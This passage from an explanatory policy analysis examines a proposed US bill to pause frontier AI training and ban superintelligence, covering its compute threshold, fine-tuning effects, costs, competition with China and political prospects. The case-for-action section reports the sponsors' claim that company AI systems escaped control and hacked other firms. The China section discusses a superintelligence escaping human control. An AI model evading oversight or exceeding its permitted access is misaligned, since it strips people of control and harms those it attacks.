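The pause would probably affect companies sooner than the ban on superintelligence would. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the new department's Secretary would adjust the figure every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one that had not already been released.

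The House bill uses the same 10^25 threshold as the EU. Developers who cross it in the EU must file a notice and take precautions, but the House bill would require them to stop.

Companies rarely publish their training compute, but outside estimates put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The leading models of 2026 are almost certainly well above the threshold. The pause would stop the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier table but not the 200-billion-parameter model, which used 9 × 10^24 operations.

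| Activity during the pause | Lawful? |
|---|---|
| Using a large model that is already public | Yes |
| Training a new model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations | No |
| Training a new model with 9 × 10^24 operations | Yes, unless it has a precursor characteristic |
| Releasing a finished large model that is still private | No |
| Continuing reinforcement learning on a large model | No |
| Fine-tuning published weights of a large model | No |
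| Buying more AI chips | Nothing in the reported terms prevents it |

The results are oddest for fine-tuning. Meta's Llama 3 405B is above the threshold, and anyone can download its weights. Suppose a university researcher adapts it to summarise medical records, using 10 million tokens of text. By the usual formula, this takes about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, or roughly an hour on 16 chips, but she would still be modifying a covered system. If she knew the model's size, she might even face prison as an "unaffiliated individual", although The Standard says that the criminal penalties apply only to "certain provisions".

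The ban on modification might also block safety work. If somebody discovered a way to make a public model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, its developer would normally retrain it to refuse. Read literally, the pause would forbid that retraining, though it might allow a separate filter that checks the model's answers. The bill needs an express exception for repairs so that developers can fix known faults in models people are already using.

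Companies could keep improving smaller models by distilling a large public model into one below the 10^25 threshold, or by finding more efficient training methods. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the Secretary would have to lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years to keep covering models with that ability. The precursor ban might catch a dangerous small model, but somebody would first have to discover what it could do.

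Companies could also spend the pause buying chips, then train much larger models as soon as it ended. Sanders' data-centre moratorium would limit that, so his two bills would work better together than alone.

The pause has no fixed end date. Companies can normally carry on while a regulator is slow to write a rule, but here an unfilled office would prolong the pause. A Senate majority that wanted the pause to continue could refuse to confirm the department's first Secretary. A president who wanted it to end could rush through weak rules and declare the department fully staffed. A deadline with a limited right to extend it would be harder to abuse in either direction.

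After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. The department could order a company to disconnect, modify or disable a dangerous system, Tom's Guide reports. The bill also includes criminal penalties.

| Bill | Earliest forbidden act | Trigger | State of mind | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
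| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Deploying without cooperating with the evaluation programme | An "advanced" AI system | None in the penalty clause | Fine of at least $1 million a day |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Building or upgrading an AI data centre | AI work at scale, or more than 20 megawatts with certain equipment | None stated | No fine or offence |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | Training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered model | 10^25 operations, as reported | Recklessness for prison, as reported | Up to 20 years; dissolution |
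| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: permanent ban | Developing, acquiring or financing a forbidden system, as reported | Superintelligence or a precursor characteristic | Recklessness for prison, as reported | Up to 20 years; dissolution |

### The case for acting now

The sponsors rely heavily on the incidents of 2026. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office said in its 3 September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had admitted that their AI systems had escaped control and hacked other companies, and that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover the July breach. Casar said the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

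In the announcement, the sponsors also cited the companies' own commitments. Meta had said it would stop development in some circumstances, OpenAI had said it would halt, and Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The sponsors claimed that none of them had taken meaningful steps to honour these commitments. That was unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training only weeks before, but the criticism is stronger against Anthropic, which had withdrawn its general commitment in February. Even when a company does pause voluntarily, it can still decide when to resume.

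Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, names two AI company employees who endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that people should not gamble on which. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in catastrophe. Their support doesn't prove they are right about the risk, but it makes it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who don't understand the technology.

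Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

### What would Americans lose?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, objected on the day of the announcement. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research, make workers more productive and lower costs for families.

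Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he says he is excited about medical breakthroughs. This partly answers the objection, because people could keep using today's public models and scientists could train specialised ones below the threshold. But Castro was talking about *more capable* systems, which the pause would delay. A general model that could design and interpret experiments might help medicine more than any specialised one, and training it would almost certainly take more than 10^25 operations.

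The dispute turns on how much the delay would reduce the risk. If a pause costs *B* in lost benefits each year and lasts *T* years, and it reduces the chance of a catastrophe costing *L* by *d*, it is worthwhile when:

**d × L > B × T**

Suppose a two-year pause costs $500 billion a year and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, close to a year of world output. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Someone who thinks the chance is 20%, and that good safety rules would remove a quarter of it, should support the pause, because that is a reduction of five percentage points. At a 0.1% chance, they should oppose it, because even removing the whole risk would not justify the cost.

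These figures are invented, and extinction is hard to price in dollars, but the example shows how Castro and Sanders can agree that AI is useful and still reach opposite conclusions. It also shows why other countries' actions matter so much, since a pause that only moved the danger abroad would have a *d* close to zero.

### Would China simply overtake?

President Trump made the competitive argument in September, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

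The objection is strong when applied to the pause. Creating a department, staffing it and writing its rules would probably take longer than the roughly six months Scher and colleagues expected a Chinese company to need to catch up. Chinese companies might slow down as they reached the frontier, because following a leader is easier than passing one, but relying on that would be reckless.

The sponsors' two practical answers are in the bill, which would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, with export controls to keep other countries from building it. Casar compared this with the agreements of the Cold War, according to Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. Export controls could slow a competitor that depended on American chips, but they would do less about chips it already had or could make itself. China might be easier to persuade after the United States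 had shown that it would accept limits too, but it might also have less reason to bargain once its main competitor had stopped.

A deeper reply is that if the sponsors are right that a superintelligence would escape human control, winning the race would not protect Americans, because an American superintelligence would be as dangerous to them as a Chinese one. This is a good answer for superintelligence itself, but a much weaker one for the precursor abilities, some of which a government could control and use. A country with the best hacking models would have an advantage in espionage and defence long before anyone built a superintelligence.

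It would therefore make sense to separate the bill's parts. The United States could ban superintelligence on its own and lose little if the definition were narrow enough. The pause on ordinary frontier models is harder to justify without at least a parallel commitment from China. In September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a more modest agreement with China, covering basic inspections and safety standards.

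### The administration's voluntary approach

In Executive Order 14409, by contrast, the administration rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, though the order includes measures on national security risks, The Standard reports. An order that Trump signed in June, apparently the same one, creates a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

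A voluntary process can let officials see a dangerous model early without a long fight in Congress or the courts. Companies have reasons to take part, since they may want the government's help with security and its goodwill in other matters. But the government learns only about the models that companies choose to share, and a developer in a hurry can legally decline.

The voluntary accord between the White House and AI companies, signed in September, has the same limitation. OpenAI's decision to let four outside organisations examine its models shows that the accord can lead to action. But a voluntary accord is least able to influence the companies that are least willing to admit inspectors.

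Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "encourage" superintelligence, "not rein it in". Common Dreams thought he didn't know the word had a specific meaning, because he had decided to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. He may have meant only that he supported AI in general. A statute would need to define the term carefully, since the president may use it for a chatbot and Sanders for a system that could overthrow the government.

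Some members of Congress have stayed closer to the administration's position. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, but Common Dreams points out that companies could ignore the guidelines.

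### After the November elections

When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Fortune said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November. The next day, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original supporters in the House, called for the party to put a pause, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda "on day 1".

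Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the existing ones in January 2027. The new Democratic majority's control of the committees will then make hearings and votes much easier to obtain. But the sponsors come from the party's progressive wing, and other Democrats may not vote to halt the country's most valuable new industry.

Even a united party would face the filibuster, which lets a Senate minority block a final vote on most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. If the bill passed, Trump could veto it, and he would have strong reason to, given his executive order and his speech at the United Nations. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has very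 little chance of becoming law before then unless many Republicans break with him or he changes his mind, though another serious incident might prompt either.

Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that American communities voted on roughly 45 local measures and passed about 33 that restricted data centres. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. The election results could help a bill like Sanders' moratorium, much of which concerns the same complaints, but they are weak evidence of whether people want to ban a kind of research.

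Narrower measures have better prospects. Hawley's testing bill had bipartisan support, and in September ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders asking for faster action on AI oversight bills. A duty to report dangerous test results or an emergency power to stop a runaway model would not require companies to get a licence, so it would conflict less directly with Executive Order 14409. Democrats could attach such a measure to a defence or spending bill that Trump wanted to sign, though they would probably have to leave out the prison sentences for it to pass.
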